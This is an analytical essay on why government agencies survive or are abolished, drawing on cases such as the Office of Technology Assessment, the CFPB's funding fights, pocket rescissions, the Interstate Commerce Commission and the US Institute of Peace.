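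A unit inside a larger agency's budget, such as the US AI centre, has the least control over its money. Unless Congress reserves an amount for the unit, the head of the parent agency can often shift the money elsewhere.

### Two agencies that lost their appropriations

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of scientific advice. By 1995 the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work.

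Republican leaders argued that the Congressional Research Service, which also works for Congress, could take over many of the office's duties. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an account written while the office was still open, critics were repeating concerns from when its founders first proposed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In June 1995 the House voted to save the office with money from the Library of Congress. The Senate rejected a similar rescue in July, and the office closed at the end of September. The House vote would have been enough to stop the office's opponents if they had needed to repeal its statute.

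Because the 1972 Act remains in force, Congress could reopen the office simply by funding it. Members have tried several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) lists a proposal to restore its funding in the 2003–2004 Congress. In 2019 a House committee proposed $6 million to restart it, but the final spending law left the money out.

By then Congress had another source of advice. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, began producing technology assessments. It had completed 16 by 2019, when it set up a dedicated office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140 (Sargent 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). A study that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO's technology assessment work. The study did not assess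 whether to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which still had its legal basis, because Congress had spent years building up GAO to do much of the same work.

The Administrative Conference of the United States brings officials and outside experts together to recommend better ways for agencies to make decisions. Congress created it in 1964 but gave it no money until 1968 (Congressional Research Service, *The Administrative Conference of the United States*, 2010). It made nearly 200 recommendations before a lack of funding ended its work on 31 October 1995, the date given in *Administrative Conference of the United States Historical Supplement* (Pritzker, 2015). The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2010) attributes the closure to a Republican budget-cutting effort that eliminated hundreds of small programmes, which suggests that hostility to the conference itself may have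 played little part.

Congress never repealed the conference's founding law, and renewed its authorisation in 2004 and 2008, but neither renewal came with money. Madia (2009), in *Government Improvement Panel Finally Funded*, reports that the first new appropriation, of $1.5 million, came in a $410 billion spending law in March 2009. The Senate confirmed a chairman a year later. In its *FY 2011 Congressional Budget Justification* (2010), the conference asked for $3.2 million and said it still had to find offices, hire staff and choose its members. The statute had preserved the conference's name and powers, but its new leaders had to rebuild the organisation.

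Vladeck, in *The Administrative Conference at Fifty*, credits the revival to the diligence of the conference's supporters. They included Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, appointed by presidents of different parties, who testified for it together in 2004. The conference also cost very little, and no other agency had taken over its role as fully as GAO had taken over technology assessment. Because all these differences favored the conference, we cannot tell from the two cases which one mattered most.

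### When a president refuses to spend

A president may withhold money even after Congress has appropriated it, which is called impoundment. Richard Nixon repeatedly withheld money from programmes he disliked, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Act lets a president ask Congress to cancel an appropriation (a rescission) and withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not pass a law cancelling the appropriation, the president must release the money, so an appropriation, like a statute, survives if Congress does nothing.

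A late request, known as a "pocket" rescission, can reverse this. Most annual appropriations expire on 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. If the president sends a request with fewer than 45 days left and freezes the money, it expires before the 45-day period ends, unless a court or Congress intervenes. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) points out that the Act does not directly address such requests. GAO and Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, consider them illegal.

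The Trump administration used a pocket rescission on $4.9 billion in foreign aid in 2025, the first by any president since 1977, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*. Aid groups had already sued over the earlier freeze and lost their constitutional claim in the appeals court on 13 August. Judge Florence Pan objected in her dissent, quoted in OPB's *President Trump can continue to withhold billions in foreign aid, court rules* (2025), that the majority had treated a president's defiance of Congress's spending decisions as merely a breach of statute.

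The majority had also ruled out a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. It deleted that passage two weeks later, in an order in *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), so such a claim was still possible. On 3 September, a district judge ordered the government to commit about $10.5 billion in aid before the funding expired, including $4 billion covered by the rescission request.

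The Supreme Court suspended the order for that $4 billion on 26 September, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). It thought the government had a plausible argument that the 1974 Act bars such lawsuits, and it gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs. The dissenting justices, quoted in Howe's *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding* (2025), objected that no appeals court had yet considered the question. The ruling was provisional, but the money was due to expire four days later, so in practice the aid groups lost it without a final decision on whether the president had broken the law.

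The administration tried again to cancel funding on 25 September 2026, this time about $810 million. The largest part, $567 million, was for services to refugees and other migrants. Only five days of the fiscal year remained, and the House was not due back until November. Collins said that the White House budget office appeared to have withheld the money for months in order to cancel it this way.

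The 2026 case had already produced one different result by early October. Housing counselling groups sued over $56 million, and Judge Jia Cobb stopped the money from expiring while she considered their request. She had not decided whether the cancellation was lawful (Hood-Nuño, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*, 2026). States had also sued, and the number of lawsuits was growing (Roll Call, *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback*, 2026).

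The legal case against pocket rescissions looks strong. *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that supports social spending, argues that a procedure for asking Congress to cancel money cannot remove the separate duty to spend it. The administration told the Supreme Court in 2025 that the 1974 Act set up a dialogue between president and Congress that private lawsuits would disrupt. That argument is hard to reconcile with a request that arrived after one chamber had gone home. No court had accepted pocket rescissions on the merits by October 2026, but courts may be unable to stop them if they decide that outsiders have no right to sue.

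The Act allows GAO's head to sue for the release of withheld money, but GAO itself depends on annual appropriations. In 2025 House Republicans advanced a bill that would have cut about $500 million from its budget and barred it from bringing such suits, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), a Washington University Law Review article, treats this as a wider weakness, since courts often cannot review how the executive branch applies spending laws.

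The danger to an agency depends partly on how it spends its money. An agency that spends most of its budget on salaries has little left to cancel in late September, while one that awards grants near the end of the fiscal year may have a great deal. Officials can delay grants to increase the amount left to cancel. The Cato Institute, which favours smaller government and thought the 2026 spending wasteful, still warns Republicans that a Democratic president could later cancel funding for defence or immigration enforcement in the same way. Fear of retaliation would restrain presidents only if they cared about their party's programmes after leaving office.

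### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises banks, lenders and debt collectors. Congress tried to make its funding fully independent of appropriators. The bureau's director decides how much it reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". The law originally capped the transfer at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Republicans won the House in the bureau's first year, but they could not cut off its money by leaving it out of a spending bill.

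Lenders then challenged the arrangement in court, arguing that the Constitution requires Congress to appropriate public money and that a standing transfer with no end date is not an appropriation. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and authorise spending for stated purposes. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch dissented because they thought the arrangement deprived Congress of meaningful control.

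The ruling left Congress free to change the arrangement, and Congress did so the next year, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers. Senate Republicans proposed lowering the cap to zero in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority, but the Senate's rules adviser found that this broke the limits on such bills. They lowered it to 6.5% instead, which cut the most the bureau could request by almost half.

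The administration meanwhile halted the bureau's work, dismissed recent recruits and tried to lay off about 90% of the staff in 2025 before judges intervened, according to *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026), a press release from the Attorney General of Oregon, one of the states that sued. That November, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal opinions, advised that the Federal Reserve had no combined earnings to transfer to the bureau. Russell Vought, the administration's budget director and the bureau's acting director, then stopped requesting money.

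The dispute was over whether "earnings" means income or profit. Suppose, in invented figures, that the Federal Reserve receives $100 billion in a year and pays $110 billion in interest. If earnings are income, it has $100 billion to fund the bureau from. If earnings are profit, it has nothing, and the bureau loses its funding whenever interest rates make the Federal Reserve unprofitable.

Three district judges chose the first reading, in December 2025, March 2026 and September 2026. In the latest case, Judge Ann Aiken of Oregon noted that the administration's version was not even a normal measure of profit, because it subtracted interest but not other expenses (National Law Review, *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, 2026). She also held that the director has a duty to request what the bureau needs, and that Vought's refusal had violated the separation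 of powers. The Oregon press release calls this a court order to request funding. According to the National Law Review, however, she cancelled Vought's decisions and declared them unlawful but declined to issue an injunction for the fiscal year about to end. By then, Vought had requested money under protest because of earlier court orders, and the Federal Reserve's finances had recovered.

The bureau therefore had money in late 2026, but its opponents still ran it. Mark Paoletta had replaced Vought as acting director on 1 August. On 17 September a Senate committee voted 13 to 11 along party lines to approve Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for permanent director. Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026) noted that the full Senate had not scheduled a vote.

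It was also unclear how many staff the bureau would keep. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) describes a June 2026 decision that stopped the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of the workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the planned cut at about half of the remaining employees and reports that the appeals court sent the plan to a district judge to examine first. The administration could still win approval for some of the cuts.

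Much of the bureau's enforcement work had already stopped. It began one public enforcement action between July 2025 and June 2026 and closed about 40% of its pending investigations, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau’s Regulatory Priorities* (2026). The bureau describes this as a shift in priorities towards cases with identifiable victims. The funding arrangement could not prevent that shift, because a director who has the money to bring cases can still choose not to.

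### When separate funding helps

Separate funding protects an agency best when a hostile legislature cannot pass a new law. The technology office would probably have survived 1995 if it had been funded like the consumer bureau, since the House had voted to keep it and a Democrat was president. The bureau kept its money through years of Republican control of the House. It became much more vulnerable when its opponents could lower the cap on its funding by simple majority and a president could appoint a director who would not ask for the money. The Supreme Court had made such an appointment easier in 2020 by ending the director's protection from dismissal.

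Separate funding can also give opponents a reason to attack an agency. Lenders who disliked the bureau's rules could argue that voters' representatives should control its budget, which is more persuasive to the public than complaining about regulation. Agencies that avoid the annual vote also have fewer chances to win allies among the legislators who handle spending. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and is funded by the fees they pay, has attracted far less hostility over its funding. Separate funding seems to become a target mainly when powerful groups already want to weaken the agency.

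The details of the transfer matter too. Vought could try to stop it because the law required a request and used a term for the Federal Reserve's income that lawyers could dispute. A law that fixed the amount and date of each payment would have removed the need for a request, although he could still have tried to leave the money unspent.

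## Clientele support and policy feedback

Organised groups can keep an agency alive, although some, like the lenders who attacked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, want to weaken it. An agency's clientele is the organised groups that benefit from its work and can defend it, such as the farmers' associations that deal with an agriculture department.

Clientele support differs from public approval. A small group that follows an agency closely can outweigh millions of people who approve of it but rarely think about it. Most people want honest food labels, but few would notice if a different department took charge of them. British retailers paid closer attention. They had clashed with the Food Standards Agency over labelling, and the agency lost that work after 2010.

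Policy feedback is the process by which an existing policy changes the interests and organisation of the groups that later support or attack it. Campbell's *Policy makes Politics* traces the idea to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of American tariffs, in which he argued that "new policies create a new politics". An agency therefore partly creates its own clientele, so one that starts with few supporters may gain more.

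### How beneficiaries become defenders

The process begins with a benefit that matters more to its recipients than to the people who pay for it. Suppose an agency gives 100 firms a total of $200 million a year, funded by 100 million taxpayers. Each firm gains $2 million, enough to pay for a lobbyist, while each taxpayer loses $2, too little to justify spending an afternoon fighting the programme.

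The beneficiaries then organise, often after the policy has started. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, gives the example of American Civil War veterans, who mobilised to demand better pensions after Congress had begun making them more generous. A policy can also help a group recruit. AARP, the American lobby for older people, sold its members health insurance before the government offered any, and later sold policies covering what the government's Medicare programme left out. People who joined for the insurance enlarged a lobby that, according to Pierson, had no equal in other countries.

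Beneficiaries also plan on the programme continuing. American workers pay for the pensions of people who have already retired, and expect the next generation to do the same for them. If each worker pays $100 a month for current pensioners and would need to save another $100 for a private pension, switching to private pensions doubles the cost to $200 until the old promises are paid off. Pierson argues that this "double-payment problem" made privatisation unthinkable under Reagan. In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments had alternated so often in the 1960s and 1970s that no earnings-related state pension had time to mature, so there were fewer promises to pay for. If those promises cost each worker $20 a month instead of $100, for example, the switch would cost $120 instead of $200. Facing this smaller problem, Margaret Thatcher's government moved many pensions into private hands.

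Finally, beneficiaries punish politicians who threaten the programme. Pierson takes the conditions for this from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. Voters must notice an effect (visibility) and be able to connect it to a government decision and to someone responsible for that decision (traceability). Punishment is also more likely if the people affected already know one another through their work or neighbourhood. Dairy farmers hear about a cut from other dairy farmers, whereas people who lose disability payments may never meet anyone else in the same position.

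Politicians who want to cut a programme can work against each of these conditions. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson studied how Reagan and Thatcher tried to cut welfare programmes. A review from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, summarises their tactics as obscuring or delaying the losses, dividing the beneficiaries, and compensating those with the most public support.

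### Which agencies attract strong support

The table applies these conditions to five kinds of public work. It is a rough guide, since many agencies do several of them.

| Work | Who benefits | Would they notice a cut? | Do they plan around it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying pensions | Retired people | At once | Yes, for decades |
| Funding local projects | Charities, universities, states | Within months | Often, when they hire staff |
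| Licensing that limits competition | Firms with licences | At once | Yes, when they buy equipment or rival firms |
| Preventing accidents | People who would otherwise have been hurt | Perhaps after accidents increase | Rarely |
| Producing advice | Officials, legislators and, indirectly, the public | Seldom | Rarely |

Agencies that prevent harm have trouble meeting almost every condition for clientele support. A miner who survives a shift does not know whether an inspection last year saved him, so the miners whom inspections have saved cannot organize into a lobby. The mine's owner, however, knows exactly what the new ventilation cost. When prevention fails, people can see the accident and trace it to the agency. This resembles Carpenter and Lewis's argument that politicians seldom hear good news about an agency to offset the bad.

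Even when prevention works, credit may arrive too late to help. Elaine Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's programme to reform government, recalls in Democracy, an American policy journal, that a federal commission recommended changes to airline safety rules in 1997. The industry and the Federal Aviation Administration resisted them. Ten years later she was surprised to read a newspaper article that credited the commission with helping to make flying safer. Politicians prefer programmes whose benefits come early and costs come late.

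Bodies that produce knowledge have a similar problem, because readers can use a report without paying for it or joining anything. The Office of Technology Assessment worked mainly for members of Congress, so few groups outside Congress had much to lose when it closed. The same was true of many British advisory committees that ministers abolished after 2010. Some research does attract supporters, especially when businesses use it every day, as farmers use weather forecasts.

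An agency without natural beneficiaries can try to build support through its reputation. In an earlier book on American departments between the 1860s and the 1920s, Daniel Carpenter, Lewis's co-author in 2004, argued that the Post Office and the Agriculture Department gained freedom from politicians by becoming known for work that nobody else could do and by building ties with many different groups, including supporters of both parties. The book is mainly about agencies' freedom to shape policy rather than their survival, but the same ties should make an agency harder to close.

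Laws that benefit the general public face the same difficulty as agencies that prevent harm. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) describes such reforms as the hardest to achieve, since they lack powerful backers and often have powerful opponents. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several of them after they became law. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed tax breaks for particular groups and lowered rates for everyone else, but did nothing to stop those groups from asking for new breaks. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code. A 1996 law to reduce farm subsidies lasted until crop prices fell, and by 2002 substantial subsidies had returned.

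Patashnik found that reforms lasted when they broke up the old alliances and gave new groups a stake. Airline deregulation ended a federal board's control of fares and routes, and airlines then built their businesses around free competition. The programme against acid rain gave power companies tradable permits to emit sulphur dioxide, so firms that could cut pollution cheaply were able to sell their spare permits. Although the programme was preventive, it created beneficiaries who would have noticed its repeal.

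### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The Interstate Commerce Commission's clientele changed over time. Hogue (2024) recounts in *Abolishing a Federal Agency*, a Congressional Research Service study, that Congress created the commission in 1887 to protect farmers, mining companies and other customers from the railways, which could charge ruinous prices wherever they had no competitor. In 1920 Congress broadened the commission's task to managing the industry's economics in the public interest, and allowed it to set minimum prices as well as maximum ones. In 1935, as trucks were taking business from the railways, Congress put trucking and bus companies under the commission too.

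Minimum prices and limits on market entry protect companies from cheaper rivals. *How to Keep the Promise To Reinvent Government*, the conservative Heritage Foundation's case for abolishing the commission, notes that regulated firms could serve only specific areas. A trucking company with permission to serve a profitable route therefore had good reason to defend the commission that regulated it.

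Congress removed much of this protection with a railway law in 1976 and laws on both railways and trucking in 1980. The truckers' association and the Teamsters, the main trucking union, opposed the trucking law, while consumer groups, farmers and companies that shipped goods supported it. The railways supported their own deregulation in 1980, but many of their customers, led by the coal industry and coal-burning power companies, objected until Congress added concessions. The commission's workforce fell from 2,168 in 1978 to 647 in 1993.

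Many of the commission's defenders continued to support it after 1980, so deregulation had not simply removed the industry's reason to do so. When Reagan tried to abolish it, the regulated industries, their employees and the chairs of the relevant congressional committees all helped stop him. As late as 1994, industry representatives argued against closing it. Some profited from the remaining rules, and others valued the commission's expertise or feared that decisions would be more political if the Department of Transportation made them.

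Opponents bypassed the committee chairs by attacking the commission's appropriation. Attempts to defund it failed in both chambers in 1993, though members of both parties voted for them. In June 1994 the House voted to end all its funding, but the final law cut the budget by a third instead. Clinton had opposed the House vote, but in January 1995 he called for the commission's abolition. The next appropriation was less than half the previous one, and more than a third of it was for severance and closing costs.

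The House vote is hard to explain by party turnover, because Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers at the time. Republicans completed the abolition after winning Congress, but both parties had begun it.

By then the commission's clientele had split. An official from the government's audit office told Congress in March 1995 that larger carriers generally wanted to end surface transport regulation. Smaller carriers and their customers wanted an independent body to take over what remained. The Department of Transportation recommended dividing the work among existing agencies. The law that Clinton signed on 29 December instead created the Surface Transportation Board, which sat inside the department but took no orders from it. The commission's members moved to the board to serve out their terms, and by 1998 it had a budget for 135 posts. In 2015 Congress moved the board out of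 the department.

The smaller firms could not save the commission, but Congress kept the independent decisions they valued most. This fits the theory, but Hogue puts more weight on politicians' declining confidence that the commission still suited the economy. Trucks had ended the railways' monopoly on much of their trade, which weakened the public case for the commission and changed what the industry wanted from it. One case is not enough to separate these influences, but it suggests that an old clientele may keep defending an agency for years after losing most of the benefits.

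### The small agencies that survived 2025

The Trump administration's attempt to cut small agencies in 2025 was a more recent test of clientele support. AmeriCorps, the federal body that supports community service through local organisations, had already lost its school volunteering programme in 2011. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, now put almost all its staff on leave and ordered an end to nearly half of its grants. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and education, DOGE sought to cut the staff by as much as 80% and cancel all the grants made under Joe Biden.

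The organisations that bore the losses noticed them immediately and knew whom to blame. State governments sued over AmeriCorps, while scholarly associations, state humanities councils and writers sued over the endowment's grants. Judges ordered the government to restore AmeriCorps staff and grants, and restored humanities grants, according to *DOGE's Final Failure*, an early 2026 analysis in the newsletter Wake Up To Politics. By September 2025, the administration had confirmed that it was spending all of AmeriCorps's money for that fiscal year.

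Grant recipients are useful allies in court because American judges hear cases only from people or organizations that have suffered a specific injury of their own. A charity that has lost a grant can easily show such an injury, while someone who might suffer in a future industrial accident usually cannot. But a specific loss does not guarantee success, as the groups that sued over foreign aid found.

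The administration then asked Congress to eliminate 46 programmes in the 2026 budget, including AmeriCorps and the humanities endowment. Wake Up To Politics compared the request with the spending laws passed by February 2026 and found that Congress had refused 44 of the eliminations. AmeriCorps received $1.25 billion. The two exceptions were an office for relocating Navajo and Hopi families, which had nearly finished its work, and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had lost its funding the previous summer.

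This result fits clientele theory but hardly tests it, because Congress spared almost everything. The survivors included the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and has no grant recipients to defend it. Procedure may explain more, because Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate to pass the regular spending bills but not to cancel the broadcasting and foreign aid money.

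The theory would predict USAID's defeat, since most of the people it helped lived abroad and could not vote. The defeat of public broadcasting is harder to explain. Local stations across the country used the money, listeners could hear the results every day, and the corporation had existed for more than half a century. But many Republicans had long regarded public broadcasters as hostile to them. If legislators worry more about their own party's voters than about local beneficiaries, a strong clientele may not protect an agency.

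*The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) describes policy feedback as "contingent, conditional, and contested", because its strength depends on what politicians and organised groups choose to do as well as on the policy itself. Even Medicare, its example of success, needed help at the start. Lyndon Johnson invited leaders of the American Medical Association to what they thought was an event about Vietnam, then had one of them promise in front of reporters that doctors would obey the new law.

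Their article also examined the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the consumer bureau. The Act had powerful opponents, and ordinary Americans could not yet see many of its promised benefits. The bureau's later troubles support their caution. Millions of borrowers each gained a little protection, while the lenders who bore the costs were already organised. A reform is not necessarily safe when a friendly party holds office, either. George H. W. Bush was vice president when the 1986 tax reform passed, but as president he pushed for new corporate tax breaks that undermined it.

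### Backlash and capture

A policy can also mobilise its opponents. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare and charged older people higher premiums to pay for it. Wealthier pensioners objected to buying coverage they already had, and Congress repealed the law almost immediately. The costs were visible, traceable and concentrated on people experienced in defending their interests. These conditions usually protect a programme when they apply to its benefits, but here they applied to its costs and helped its opponents.

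An agency that regulates many industries may create broader opposition than one that regulates a single industry and faces only that industry's lobby. Pierson cites David Vogel's study of the American regulatory laws of the early 1970s. Because these laws affected companies of all kinds, executives discovered that they had common interests and formed or revived organisations that represented firms across the economy, including the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

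Support from regulated firms carries the opposite danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery. As Pierson explains, a government that intervenes in an industry often depends on it for information and skilled staff, which gives firms influence over the government's decisions. An agency that also relies on those firms to defend it in the legislature has another reason to avoid offending them. The same concern applies when AI companies support the public bodies that test their products.

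Much of the Interstate Commerce Commission's change of purpose, commonly cited as an example of capture, came from Congress, which told it to look after the health of the transport industry. Its history still shows how protecting firms can sustain an agency at the public's expense. Truckers fought to keep rules that limited competition, and their customers paid for them. By the 1970s, the rules that had won the commission its defenders had also become a strong argument against it, because many politicians doubted that they were worth their cost to the economy.

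A captured regulator may therefore last longer while doing less of what its founders intended. Carpenter's account of agencies with varied supporters suggests a partial remedy. A regulator with support from scientists, consumers and some of the firms it oversees is less likely to depend on any one group so heavily that it gives in to that group's demands. But these groups seldom want the same things from the regulator, and the firms usually have the most money and the best information.

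No one knows how often clientele support or policy feedback decides whether an agency survives. Pierson complained in 1993 that scholars had collected persuasive examples of feedback without establishing how common it was, and Lewis's later survival models lacked a measure of clientele strength. A better test would compare agencies with similar legal protection and political enemies but different numbers of organised beneficiaries.

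## Bipartisan origins and national-security missions

Supporters of an agency without a strong clientele can still defend it by arguing that both parties created it or that it protects the country from attack. A bipartisan origin should weaken one motive for closing an agency, since neither party can treat it as purely the work of its rivals. A security mission should make politicians of either party afraid of what might happen if they closed the agency. The evidence for both defences is weaker than their popularity suggests.

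### Three meanings of "bipartisan"

An agency may have a bipartisan origin because members of both parties voted for its founding law, or because each party controlled part of the government at the time. Neither guarantees that both parties will keep supporting it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American computer networks and infrastructure, was created in 2018, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but the final bill passed with no recorded votes against it. The 1998 Act that abolished the US Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency passed under divided government. Clinton had vetoed an earlier reorganisation bill in 1996, so his decision to sign this one reflected a bargain more than a shared view.

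Most of the statistical research on this subject follows laws rather than agencies. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. They found that laws were more likely to be amended when they had passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. Diverse coalitions produced less durable laws than strong, unified ones, which could entrench the policies they wanted. This contradicts the usual claim that bipartisan origins make laws more durable, at least if divided government is used as the measure of bipartisanship.

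Their later project for the National Science Foundation, which ran from 2010 to 2013, separates the conditions more clearly. According to the project report, copied on the grants database Grantome, laws lasted longer without amendment when they passed under unified government, and also when they were less divisive and less complex. Broad agreement on a law therefore seems to help it last, while passing it under divided government seems to make it less durable. The project also set out to test bipartisan agreements directly, but the report lists no result for them.

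Jordan Ragusa studied repeals and reached a different conclusion about divided government. He took political scientist David Mayhew's list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress first repealed at least one provision of each. He reported in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010) that laws passed under divided government were more durable, but only when he observed them for long enough. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell.

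Lewis's 2004 study of agency design provides the most direct evidence on agencies. In his main model, agencies created under divided government lasted an estimated 4% longer than others, with a 95% interval from about 22% shorter to 40% longer. The model controlled for agencies' legal basis and other design features, so its estimate would exclude any benefit agencies got from divided government producing stronger statutes.

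| Study | What could happen to a law or agency | Effect of divided government at its creation |
|---|---|---|
| Maltzman and Shipan | Amendment of a significant law | More likely |
| Ragusa, in LegBranch | Repeal of at least one provision of a landmark law | Less likely over a long period |
| Lewis | Termination of an agency | No clear effect |

Both results for laws can be right because an amendment may strengthen a law, whereas a repeal removes part of it. A compromise often leaves details that both parties want to adjust later, but gives neither a strong reason to undo the whole law. Ragusa's measure is also a poor guide to survival. In 2010 he estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision of Obama's health care law if Republicans won only the House. Republicans did win only the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting rule that many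 Democrats also disliked. The law would count as partly repealed in his data, although it remained in force.

### Later support matters more than the founding vote

Who holds power later has a clearer effect. In Ragusa's model, divided government after passage reduced a law's hazard of repeal by 25%, and the hazard was 20% lower if the enacting party still controlled at least one chamber. If these effects multiply, a law with both advantages has a hazard 40% lower than one with neither. This resembles the evidence that agencies are safer when their supporters hold a veto point. It also fits the finding that Congress is more likely to change or end programmes after party control has switched.

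Repeals need a motivated majority in Congress as well as a friendly president. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found that major repeals between 1877 and 2012 clustered in periods when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently returned from a long spell in the minority. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995, for example, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208% increase). Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

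A law that both parties passed may have fewer opponents, but it may also have fewer committed defenders. Ragusa argues in *Undoing Past Policies* that parties defend their own laws partly to protect their reputation on an issue and partly to deny their rivals a victory. If neither party regards a law as its own achievement, repealing it is less of a victory for its opponents, but nobody has as much reason to organise to defend it. The founding vote alone is not enough to predict which effect will be stronger.

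Two laws from August 2022 illustrate the difference that bipartisan support can make. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American semiconductor factories, passed with the votes of 17 Republican senators and 24 House Republicans. The Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy, passed a few days later with no Republican votes. After the 2024 election, Ragusa expected both laws to survive largely intact because they benefited companies in Republican districts. But in July 2025, a Republican Congress cut back many of the clean energy subsidies and raised the tax credit for semiconductor factories from 25% to 35%.

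The pair is consistent with the idea that bipartisan support protects a policy, but semiconductor factories also had a national-security justification, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the votes. Bipartisan support also did not protect every body working under the semiconductor law. In August 2025, without needing Congress to repeal anything, the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion that the Biden administration had committed to Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a semiconductor research centre.

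### The US Institute of Peace

The US Institute of Peace had a bipartisan origin in nearly every sense. Senators from both parties campaigned for it, and Congress created it in 1984 to study and teach ways of resolving conflicts abroad. Democrats controlled the House at the time, and Republicans held the Senate and the presidency. Ronald Reagan signed the founding law, but it was part of a large defence bill, so his signature is weak evidence that he wanted the institute.

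The law gave the institute unusually strong protection. Its board had fifteen voting members, no more than eight of them from one party. Three sat on it because of their government jobs, and the president appointed the other twelve with the Senate's consent. The president could dismiss appointed members only for specified kinds of misconduct or incapacity, or on the recommendation of eight board members or of certain congressional committees. When Reagan signed the law, he said that this clause did not restrict a president's constitutional power to remove them.

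Support in Congress later fluctuated, but not along party lines. In February 2011 the House voted to eliminate the institute's funding, on an amendment from a Democrat and a Republican who both considered the institute wasteful. The final spending law kept it open because enough people in Congress still wanted it, which a 1984 vote could not guarantee.

In February 2025, Donald Trump ordered the institute to shrink to the minimum required by law. In March he dismissed the appointed board members, leaving only the three government officials on the board, who replaced the institute's president. Staff refused to let DOGE, the cost-cutting team, take over the building, but it got in with help from the police. The new leaders then dismissed most headquarters staff and transferred the building to the government's property agency.

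On 19 May, Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the takeover was unlawful. She held that the institute did not exercise the president's executive power, so Congress could protect its board from dismissal. Staff returned, but on 27 June an appeals court suspended her ruling, reasoning that the institute probably did exercise executive power through its work abroad. The administration regained control and dismissed most of the staff again. In December 2025 the State Department added Trump's name to the institute's title. The appeal was still undecided at the end of the year.

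The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Slaughter* makes the dismissed board members' case harder. Congress can still protect members of a body that has no executive power, so their best argument is that their body has none, which Howell accepted. But even if they finally win, it would be easier to restore their legal authority than the organisation they had run.

Bipartisan origins may still have helped the institute, since it had lasted four decades and Congress did not vote to abolish it in 2025. Ragusa had warned that presidents can undo policies without repealing laws. Bipartisan support may prevent hostile legislation but do little to stop a president from taking over an agency. To stop a takeover, the agency's supporters would need to win in court quickly or persuade members of the president's party to use their control over money and appointments.

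### Why a security mission might protect an agency

Fear of blame is probably the most intuitive reason to spare a security agency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president would gain one unit of political credit by closing a counter-terrorism office. The chance of a serious attack is 2% a year with or without the office, but if an attack followed the closure, the president would be blamed and lose 100 units. The expected loss in the first year is then two units, twice the gain. The office can therefore survive without preventing any attacks, because people believe it might.

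This reverses the usual problem of agencies that prevent harm, because voters would notice a decision to close the office if an attack came soon afterwards. The protection is weaker when cuts are gradual or several agencies share the work, because voters and journalists find it harder to trace a failure to one decision.

Secrecy adds to this protection. If few people know what an agency does, its critics have little evidence to use against it. Its supporters also have little evidence of success to share with the public, so the agency depends on the confidence of people with access to its work, such as the legislators who oversee military and intelligence agencies. Many of these legislators represent districts with military bases or defence contractors, and they can add provisions to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year since the early 1960s.

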